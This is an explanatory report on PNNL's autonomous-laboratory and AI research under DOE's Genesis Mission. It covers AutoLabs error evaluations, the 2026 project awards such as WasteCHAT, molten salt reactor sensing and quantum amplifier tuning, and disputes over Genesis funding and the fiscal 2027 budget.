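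PNNL could test its checks by secretly miscalibrating one instrument and counting how many rounds pass before the system stops. PNNL does not appear to have published such a test.

### What PNNL has tested

"Assured autonomy" is PNNL's term for autonomous systems that are reliable, safe and trustworthy. The Center's goals include research on assurance, but PNNL does not appear to have published error rates for ARCADIA or for SciLink's reviewing agents. PNNL says that MIRAL, its automated battery laboratory, runs hundreds of experiments a day with fewer errors than people make by hand, but it gives neither error rate.

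The best figures come from AutoLabs, a separate PNNL system that turns a scientist's request into instructions for Big Kahuna, a robot that mixes, heats and stirs chemicals. Writing these instructions normally takes a scientist and an engineer up to several weeks, according to PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026).

In *AutoLabs*, Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2025) tested 20 versions of the system on five experiments, from a simple set of calibration samples to a timed reaction that used two sets of vials. They ran each version ten times and compared its instructions with a correct procedure written by people. The versions used OpenAI's GPT-4o, the reasoning model o3-mini, or both.

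The version that was most accurate on chemical amounts had a typical error of about 3% of the range in the correct procedure. Another version scored 0.87 out of 1 for choosing the right steps. This score falls when the AI adds unnecessary steps or leaves out necessary ones. Some of the extra steps were harmless, such as adding water in several portions instead of one.

The choice of model made the most difference. Models without reasoning often listed the right steps but got the amounts wrong. In one experiment, they treated a 1% solution of ethylene carbonate as if it were the pure chemical. Giving the agents calculators did not always help. One agent looked up "ammonia" instead of "28% ammonia", so the calculator used the wrong concentration.

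AutoLabs can check its own work in two ways. In guided checks, a model goes through a list of common mistakes, such as inconsistent units or missing delays. In unguided checks, a reasoning model reviews the whole procedure up to five times. Guided checks improved the steps more, while unguided checks were better at correcting the amounts, where they cut the error by over half in most types of system. Ordinary rule-based software then writes most of the robot's file, because Panapitiya and colleagues found that it made no formatting mistakes.

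Human review was less reliable than PNNL's plans might suggest. An expert engineer improved most of the results but overlooked some errors, including missing stirring commands and an unnecessary delay. When three data scientists and software engineers with little chemistry background answered the system's questions, its results on the simple and moderately difficult experiments were worse than when it worked without human answers. A checkpoint therefore needs a person with the right expertise and a clear list of what to inspect.

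Panapitiya said in June that AutoLabs had successfully translated every experiment, but the robot fully carried out only two of the five (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *Inside AutoLabs*). Instructions for the first four loaded correctly every time, while those for the fifth had occasional problems. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes than those tested. But the scores mostly measure verification, and a perfect set of instructions would not reveal that Big Kahuna's scales were wrong.

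### Errors in other AI systems

Other studies also find that doing the steps well is different from reaching a sound conclusion. *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes "workflow autonomy", the reliable execution of a plan, from "epistemic autonomy", the production of claims that survive scrutiny. It notes that researchers tend to test workflow autonomy, although epistemic autonomy provides most of the value. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites a 2025 evaluation in *Nature Communications* in which AI systems that answered questions about a field well were not reliably competent in the laboratory.

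The closest real case to the faulty sensor comes from A-Lab, an autonomous materials laboratory at Berkeley Lab. Its team reported making dozens of new compounds in 2023, but according to Ferreira da Silva and colleagues, later analysis found that many were ordered versions of known disordered materials. One had also been in the AI's training data. The automated analysis of the crystal structures was below the standard an expert would accept. All of these errors could have occurred with the robots working properly, and the team published a correction in 2026.

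*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that an experiment can give a reliable result without showing that the result is new or why it happened. SciLink searches the literature to assess whether a finding is new, but a high novelty score could mean a discovery, a gap in the search or a bad measurement.

Ferreira da Silva and colleagues also cite tests in which agents did well on scientific questions but completed only a small fraction of open-ended research tasks. Many of those tests date from 2025, and models have improved quickly since then. Independent measurements will probably still be needed as models improve, because even a much better model cannot detect an inaccurate instrument from one consistent set of readings.

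One remedy for errors like A-Lab's is to let an agent refuse to answer. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe an agent for analysing X-ray patterns that reports when a sample is outside its scope instead of forcing a fit. When repeated attempts fail, SciLink instead gradually relaxes some of its constraints on how to do the analysis, and a verification step checks whether each change has improved the result. PNNL has not published how often that step accepts a poor fit.

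## The awards of July and October 2026 and the dispute over funding

In March 2026, DOE invited research teams to compete for $293 million of Genesis Mission funding. PNNL is involved in 42 of the 278 projects DOE selected in July and leads 16 of them. Nearly all of the 278 are nine-month trials. Larger versions would need money from Congress, which had not passed a 2027 budget for the Mission by late November.

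### Phase I and Phase II

DOE offered two kinds of award. Phase I supports a team for nine months to test whether an AI method is promising. Phase II lasts three years, pays between $6 million and $15 million, and is meant for teams of 15 to 25 people from different sectors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE announces Genesis Mission request for applications*. Teams could apply for Phase II directly, and DOE expects to move some Phase I projects into Phase II.

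DOE gave no total for the July awards. Idaho National Laboratory (INL), which leads the largest project, describes Phase I funding as "modest" on its *Prometheus* page. According to Virginia Tech (2026), the teams also get access to the Genesis platform, including AI models, software for building agents and DOE's supercomputers.

In remarks reported by MeriTalk, DOE chief of staff Carl Coe said the call drew about 5,000 submissions, compared with the few hundred that a major DOE call normally draws. In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), Gil put the total at about two and a half times that of DOE's next largest call. The applicants came from all 50 states, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026).

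On 22 July the Department of Energy (DOE) chose 278 projects, roughly one for every 18 submissions. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four. Selection only opens negotiations over an award. In an August summary of its biology and environment projects, DOE warned that it could cancel those negotiations and withdraw a selection for any reason.

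### PNNL's 16 projects

PNNL leads more of the July projects than several larger or better-known laboratories. Berkeley Lab leads 13, Livermore ten, Oak Ridge nine, Los Alamos seven and Sandia six. Counting partnerships narrows the gap with Oak Ridge, which joins another 32 projects for a total of 41, compared with PNNL's 42. Livermore is a partner on 19 projects (DanvilleSanRamon, 2026) and Sandia on 17 (Sandia National Laboratories, *Sandia selected to lead six Genesis Mission projects, partner on 17 others*). These counts don't show how much money each laboratory will receive, since one Phase II award can be worth more than many Phase I awards together.

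| Purpose | Projects that PNNL leads |
|---|---|
| Nuclear energy and cleanup | Searching nuclear waste records; monitoring molten salt reactors; recovering uranium underground |
| Oil, gas and geothermal energy | Managing fractures in shale gas wells; fast simulation of geothermal reservoirs |
| Water and weather | Predicting water supplies; modelling how turbulence helps clouds produce rain; improving seasonal forecasts |
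| Manufacturing and design | Fuel cells; turbines and other parts that guide fluids; microelectronics that combine proteins with very thin materials |
| Biology | Growing algae in ponds |
| Physics and quantum devices | Tuning quantum amplifiers; sorting signals from a neutrino experiment as they arrive |
| Computing and the grid | Moving AI workflows between computers; SwiftFlow-EMT, the grid simulation project |

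Some of the teams have set targets that outsiders could check. The geothermal team wants an AI model to run at least 100 times faster than a full simulation after six months and 1,000 times faster after nine. The algae team has to cut the error in its seven-day growth forecasts by at least 30% compared with PNNL's existing model. It will test the forecasts first on old data not used to train the AI and then in an indoor pond simulator. The fuel cell team aims to predict the quality of a ceramic layer with a relative error below 15%, using more than 500 manufacturing records that PNNL has collected over 25 years.

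The water project could also provide evidence about SciLink, PNNL's set of research agents. With the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, PNNL will use SciLink to help predict late-summer river flow and groundwater levels in an Illinois watershed, then compare the results with a version of the work done without agents. If the forecasts made with agents are better, the team will still have to show that the agents caused the improvement, because the project also introduces faster models.

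PNNL now lists 29 projects that it has joined but does not lead, and eight of them are about clouds, rain or storms. In one, led by Stanford University, researchers will look for atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air that bring heavy rain to the West Coast) in old earthquake records. Storms make the ground vibrate slightly, and seismometers have recorded those vibrations for more than a century, while satellite records go back only about 40 years.

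### A search tool for nuclear waste records

WasteCHAT is for the staff who clean up the Hanford Site, the former plutonium factory near Richland. Its underground tanks hold radioactive waste with a complicated history, and some of what DOE knows about them exists only in old reports or in the memories of people close to retirement. Matt Asmussen of PNNL leads the project.

The tool uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from documents that software has just looked up, instead of relying on what it learned in training:

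1. PNNL divides the records into short passages and labels each with details such as the date, the tank and the origin of the sample. Specialists check the labels.
2. A second AI model converts every passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers.
3. When an engineer asks a question, the software finds the passages that are closest to it.
4. The language model writes an answer from those passages and cites them.

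The labels matter because records from different years disagree. If a 1995 report gave one figure for the aluminium in a tank and a 2015 report corrected it, then without dates the tool could quote and cite the first report correctly and still give the engineer the wrong number.

PNNL will start with safety analysis reports and the Best Basis Inventory, a database of what each Hanford tank contains, along with the inventory's supporting technical records. Later the team hopes to train a foundation model for nuclear cleanup that would also work at other sites.

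PNNL's stated measure of success is whether WasteCHAT can answer questions that span decades of chemistry and operations "in minutes rather than days". PNNL has not published a target for accuracy, which matters at least as much in this work. One way to measure accuracy would be to give the tool questions that specialists have already answered, then count the correct answers and the citations that support them. The project summary names no outside partners.

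Asmussen is also PNNL's contact for three waste projects led elsewhere. Savannah River National Laboratory leads two, one on the chemistry of radioactive salt waste and one on vitrification, which turns waste into glass. Results from a small glass melter often fail to predict how a full-sized one will behave. Vanderbilt University leads the third, which models how chemicals in the waste dissolve, settle or escape as gas.

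### Monitoring molten salt reactors

A molten salt reactor uses hot liquid salt as its coolant, and in many designs the salt also contains the dissolved fuel. Operators need to monitor the salt's composition constantly because impurities can corrode the reactor. Standard chemical tests are too slow or use instruments that cannot survive inside the reactor.

An electrochemical sensor can identify substances in the salt by applying a changing voltage and measuring the current, because different substances react at different voltages. Voltage is a difference between two points, so the sensor needs a reference electrode whose potential stays constant. Current systems use simple "quasi-reference" electrodes, which drift over time.

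Suppose one corrosion product gives a signal at 0.50 volts and a harmless metal gives one at 0.56. If the reference drifts by 0.06 volts, the software could misidentify the corrosion product as the harmless metal. Signals from a mixture of substances also overlap, which makes them hard to tell apart even when the reference is steady.

Kent Detrick's team at PNNL plans to take measurements with several probes, including quasi-reference electrodes and more stable ones, and to train AI to recognise and subtract the drift. The AI would then reduce the overlapping signals to a few figures for the salt's chemistry and the condition of the electrodes, each with an uncertainty. It would also score how unusual the latest readings are, so that a reactor's control system could respond early.

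This method comes closer than most of PNNL's autonomy work to dealing with a faulty instrument, because the AI can check the other electrodes against the stable one. It could still fail if heat or corrosion affected all the electrodes in the same way.

PNNL will judge the project by the quality of its data, how soon readings are available and how well it detects anomalies, but PNNL's summary gives no numbers for these. The most convincing test would be to compare the readings with laboratory analysis of salt samples taken at the same time. PNNL names no partners, though it intends other Genesis teams to build the software into their own reactor tools.

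### Recovering uranium underground

Some companies extract uranium without digging it out, a method called in situ recovery. They pump a solution down wells to dissolve the uranium in the rock, then pump the liquid back up through other wells. If the solution flows mainly through the easiest channels, it misses some of the uranium. It can also escape the mining area, which the industry calls an excursion.

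The operator can change the pumping rates but cannot see the rock between the wells. PNNL's Glenn Hammond and colleagues will use data from Lost Creek, a mine owned by the company Ur-Energy, to find better rates. The data include measurements taken down the wells, pumping tests and past pumping records. The method has four steps:

1. The team creates many possible versions of the underground rock, all consistent with the measurements.
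2. PFLOTRAN, a program that simulates how fluids flow and react underground, calculates what happens in each version. The model covers a standard "five-spot" pattern, which has one well in the middle of four others.
3. The team trains a fast AI model to imitate PFLOTRAN, and an optimisation program uses it to try far more pumping plans than PFLOTRAN could.
4. PFLOTRAN recalculates the most promising plans, and the AI model learns from any errors.

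The program has to recover as much uranium as possible while limiting the risk of an excursion. It limits the risk with a chance constraint, a rule that a plan must be safe in at least a certain share of the possible versions. For example, plan A might recover 80% of the uranium on average but let solution escape in 30 of 200 versions (15%), while plan B might recover 76% and fail in four (2%). If plans may fail in at most 5% of versions, the program rejects A and keeps B.

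The project would succeed if the solution reached more of the ore, and less of the solution escaped, than in simulations of ordinary pumping. PNNL has not said how large an improvement it wants. PFLOTRAN is used to produce both the training data and the final score, so if all 200 versions of the rock leave out a real crack, every plan will look safer than it is. Ur-Energy's past records could expose some such errors, but only a trial at the mine would show whether a new plan recovers more uranium.

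### Tuning quantum amplifiers

The Autonomous Quantum Amplifier Workflow Optimization and Learning Framework (AQUA-WOLF), led by Christian Boutan, uses AI to tune parametric amplifiers, which strengthen extremely faint microwave signals while adding almost as little noise as quantum physics allows. Some quantum computers need such amplifiers to read out their results, and so do quantum sensors and experiments that search for dark matter. In its July release, PNNL (2026) summarised the project more broadly, as using AI "to help tune quantum computers".

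This kind of amplifier works well only at certain settings, and finding them by hand takes an operator a lot of time. AQUA-WOLF's AI agent would change the settings, measure the amplifier's performance and use the result to choose the next settings, with no person involved.

There is usually no single best setting, because one that strengthens the signal more may also add more noise. The agent will therefore map the trade-off. For example, it might keep one setting that multiplies the signal's power by 100 with little noise and another that multiplies it by 200 with somewhat more noise. It would discard a third that multiplies the power by only 90 with as much noise as the second. A researcher could then choose one of the remaining settings and switch to another during an experiment.

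PNNL will test the agent on real devices at several unnamed institutions. The project succeeds if the agent finds good settings much faster than people do and if a new laboratory can use it without an expert's help. A harder test is whether an agent trained on one type of amplifier learns to tune a fundamentally different type more quickly. PNNL expects this to work because the same basic equations describe both.

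This should be the easiest of the four projects to judge, because the amplifier gives a measured result quickly and the team can compare the agent with a skilled operator on the same device. PNNL plans to release the software and contribute the data to shared collections, which would let other laboratories repeat the comparison.

### Prometheus

The largest July award, $60 million over three years, went to Prometheus, a project to halve both the time it takes to deploy a nuclear reactor and the cost of running it. INL leads it with Argonne, Oak Ridge and Sandia. INL's list of partners also includes four universities and 25 companies, but not PNNL. Microsoft, one of the partners, has made a separate $60 million commitment to nuclear work.

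Prometheus received the first Phase II award that DOE announced, worth four times the normal maximum. It began as a ModCon seed project. The team plans to use AI, with people supervising, to design reactors, prepare licence applications, plan construction and monitor operating plants. It has built a prototype of the software and aims to put a full version on the Genesis platform by March 2027.

Industry has promised more than $200 million on top of DOE's money. According to INL's project page, $30 million of this is cash, so most of the contribution is software, computing, data and other help in kind. INL's *Genesis Mission funds AI innovation to speed up safe, affordable nuclear energy* (2026) lists the $200 million and the $30 million of "industry capital" side by side, as if they were separate. Companies that contribute at least $10 million get a seat on the board of the project's industry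 consortium.

INL promises to record how long each task takes before introducing AI, and to publish the tests and data so others can repeat the comparison. PNNL has not made a similar promise for ACMAS or AMP2, where a recorded baseline would be just as useful.

PNNL's nuclear projects could still contribute indirectly. Its software for molten salt sensors would suit the part of Prometheus that deals with plant operations. PNNL is also working with the Georgia Institute of Technology on a system that monitors small reactors for faults and cyberattacks, and with the Colorado School of Mines to compare ways to recycle nuclear fuel.

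### The October awards

On 8 October, DOE announced 12 more Phase II awards worth $159 million, an average of about $13 million each, and six more Phase I projects. The same day, it announced $96 million for early-career researchers and a new graduate fellowship, according to *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026). DOE counts 297 projects in the Mission's first year, one more than the total of the July and October selections.

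Gil said that the Phase II teams had "already demonstrated what is possible". Some had earlier results from ModCon's seed projects or other research, but the demonstrations cannot have come from July's Phase I projects, because those last nine months and only 11 weeks had passed.

The next day, PNNL announced that the Mission would draw on its expertise for "Five New SI-Driven Projects". Three of them are almost certainly the Phase II projects on PNNL's Genesis page. PNNL leads none of the three, and it names one researcher for each without describing that person's tasks.

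| Phase II project | Lead | Purpose | PNNL researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI4HPC | Argonne | Use AI to update and speed up DOE's scientific software | Andrew Lumsdaine |
| MAESTRO | University of California, Irvine | Use a team of AI agents to map and manage geothermal reservoirs | Kevin Rosso |
| MOAT-Core | Berkeley Lab | Build shared AI tools for running and designing particle accelerators | Malachi Schram |

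PNNL's likely role is clearest in AI4HPC, because one of the programs the team will update is NWChem, which PNNL is already adapting for ModCon. The project also has an unusually good test of its new system. The team will do each task with and without the system under the same conditions, then compare how many tasks it finishes, how much human help they need, how long they take and what they cost. It will also check that the new code gives scientifically correct answers.

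In MAESTRO, a central language model will pass questions to agents that specialise in different kinds of physics, such as heat, water flow or earthquakes. The agents will use data from 20 geothermal sites, and the team hopes to shorten the development of a commercial reservoir by up to 35%. Rosso also leads PNNL's own geothermal project from July. Its fast models could be useful in MAESTRO, and both projects use PFLOTRAN.

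MOAT-Core is a newer area of work for PNNL. The project grew out of a ModCon seed team of seven national laboratories that did not include PNNL. The team's software, Osprey, already works at nearly a dozen accelerators.

The other two new projects are probably Phase I awards that other institutions lead. PNNL's page now lists 45 Phase I projects, three more than in July, but does not mark which are new. The laboratory still leads 16. The page also omits two projects, one on clouds and one on water for power plants, for which DOE's August summary lists PNNL as a partner.

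### Where the money comes from

By November, there were reports that DOE's science office was diverting money from other research to the Genesis Mission. Gil, who runs both the office and the mission, "pushed back" on these reports in an interview, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang 2026). The published figures support part of the claim but aren't enough to confirm or refute it.

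The December 2025 awards totaled $320 million. Congress had approved only $150 million for AI models in July 2025, so at least $170 million came from another source. DOE had opened some of the competitions for these awards before the Mission began, and it might have spent that money in much the same way without the Mission.

The July awards show more clearly that existing research programmes are paying for part of Genesis. DOE's long-established Biological and Environmental Research programme supports 58 of the projects, some jointly with other DOE programmes.

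Whether that counts as diverting money depends on what the programme would otherwise have funded. The 58 projects cover enzymes, clouds, groundwater and other subjects that it has studied for years. Cloud scientists who want to use AI may have gained a new source of support, possibly at the expense of colleagues who need new instruments instead. DOE could resolve the dispute by publishing the number and value of its ordinary grants in each field before and after the Mission began.

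The biology and environment programme supports three of the projects PNNL leads, on water, clouds and seasonal forecasts, and many of those it joins. If the programme pays for these projects by making fewer ordinary grants, PNNL could win Genesis awards but lose other work in the same fields.

The overall effect of the Genesis awards on PNNL is hard to estimate because the laboratory has not given their value or the number of staff they support. The awards therefore cannot be compared with its total budget or with the job cuts it made before AMP2 opened. Some of the researchers it names are responsible for several projects. Asmussen has four, and PNNL will need enough people to carry them out.

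Funding at other agencies is also in dispute. In July, the White House announced $5 billion of federal commitments to AI for science. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Kratsios told a House committee that the money would come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. When lawmakers at the same hearing asked about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants, Kratsios said he did not know the details.

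The $5 billion therefore mostly reflects decisions about how to use agencies' budgets, and much of it has little to do with DOE's laboratories. GovConWire reports that the defence department expects to commit more than $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, together about 30% of the total. NSF has set aside $380 million for 20 autonomous laboratories, which could become partners or competitors of PNNL's autonomous laboratories.

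Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, told Tech Policy Press that Genesis should be part of a wider research portfolio, not a substitute for other agencies' work. This objection is stronger than the claim that DOE has moved money around, because AI models for science are trained on data from experiments and observations, many of which other agencies pay for. Cutting those to fund AI could eventually leave less data for training the models.

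Gil told Axios in June that the Mission needs a larger research budget and a bipartisan law to make it permanent. In November, he told Wilkinson that a shortage of money was keeping the Mission from having as much impact as it should. If Congress refuses to provide more, DOE will have to run a smaller programme or take more money from its existing programmes, and the complaint about diverted money will become harder to dismiss.

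### The fiscal 2027 budget

The White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. Both chambers rejected the request. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee published a draft bill that would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices.

The Senate figure is about 39% of the White House request, but the two don't cover quite the same things. The White House wanted the money for a single office that would also work on quantum computing, while the Senate figure is a ceiling on spending for Genesis work in several offices. It would also limit how much DOE could move into the Mission from elsewhere in those offices, which would partly address the concern about other research.

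Congress had not passed a final bill when Wilkinson reported on the negotiations on 23 November. DOE and its laboratories are operating at fiscal 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law that expires at midnight on 11 December. Funding will lapse unless lawmakers agree on a budget or extend the stopgap by then.

The delay matters more for long projects than for short ones. INL describes its $60 million for Prometheus as "subject to appropriations", so the project's later years depend on future budgets. PNNL's 16 projects need less money, but a team that started in August 2026 will finish in May 2027 and may then want a Phase II award. By then, DOE will be two-thirds of the way through the fiscal year, under whatever budget Congress has agreed.
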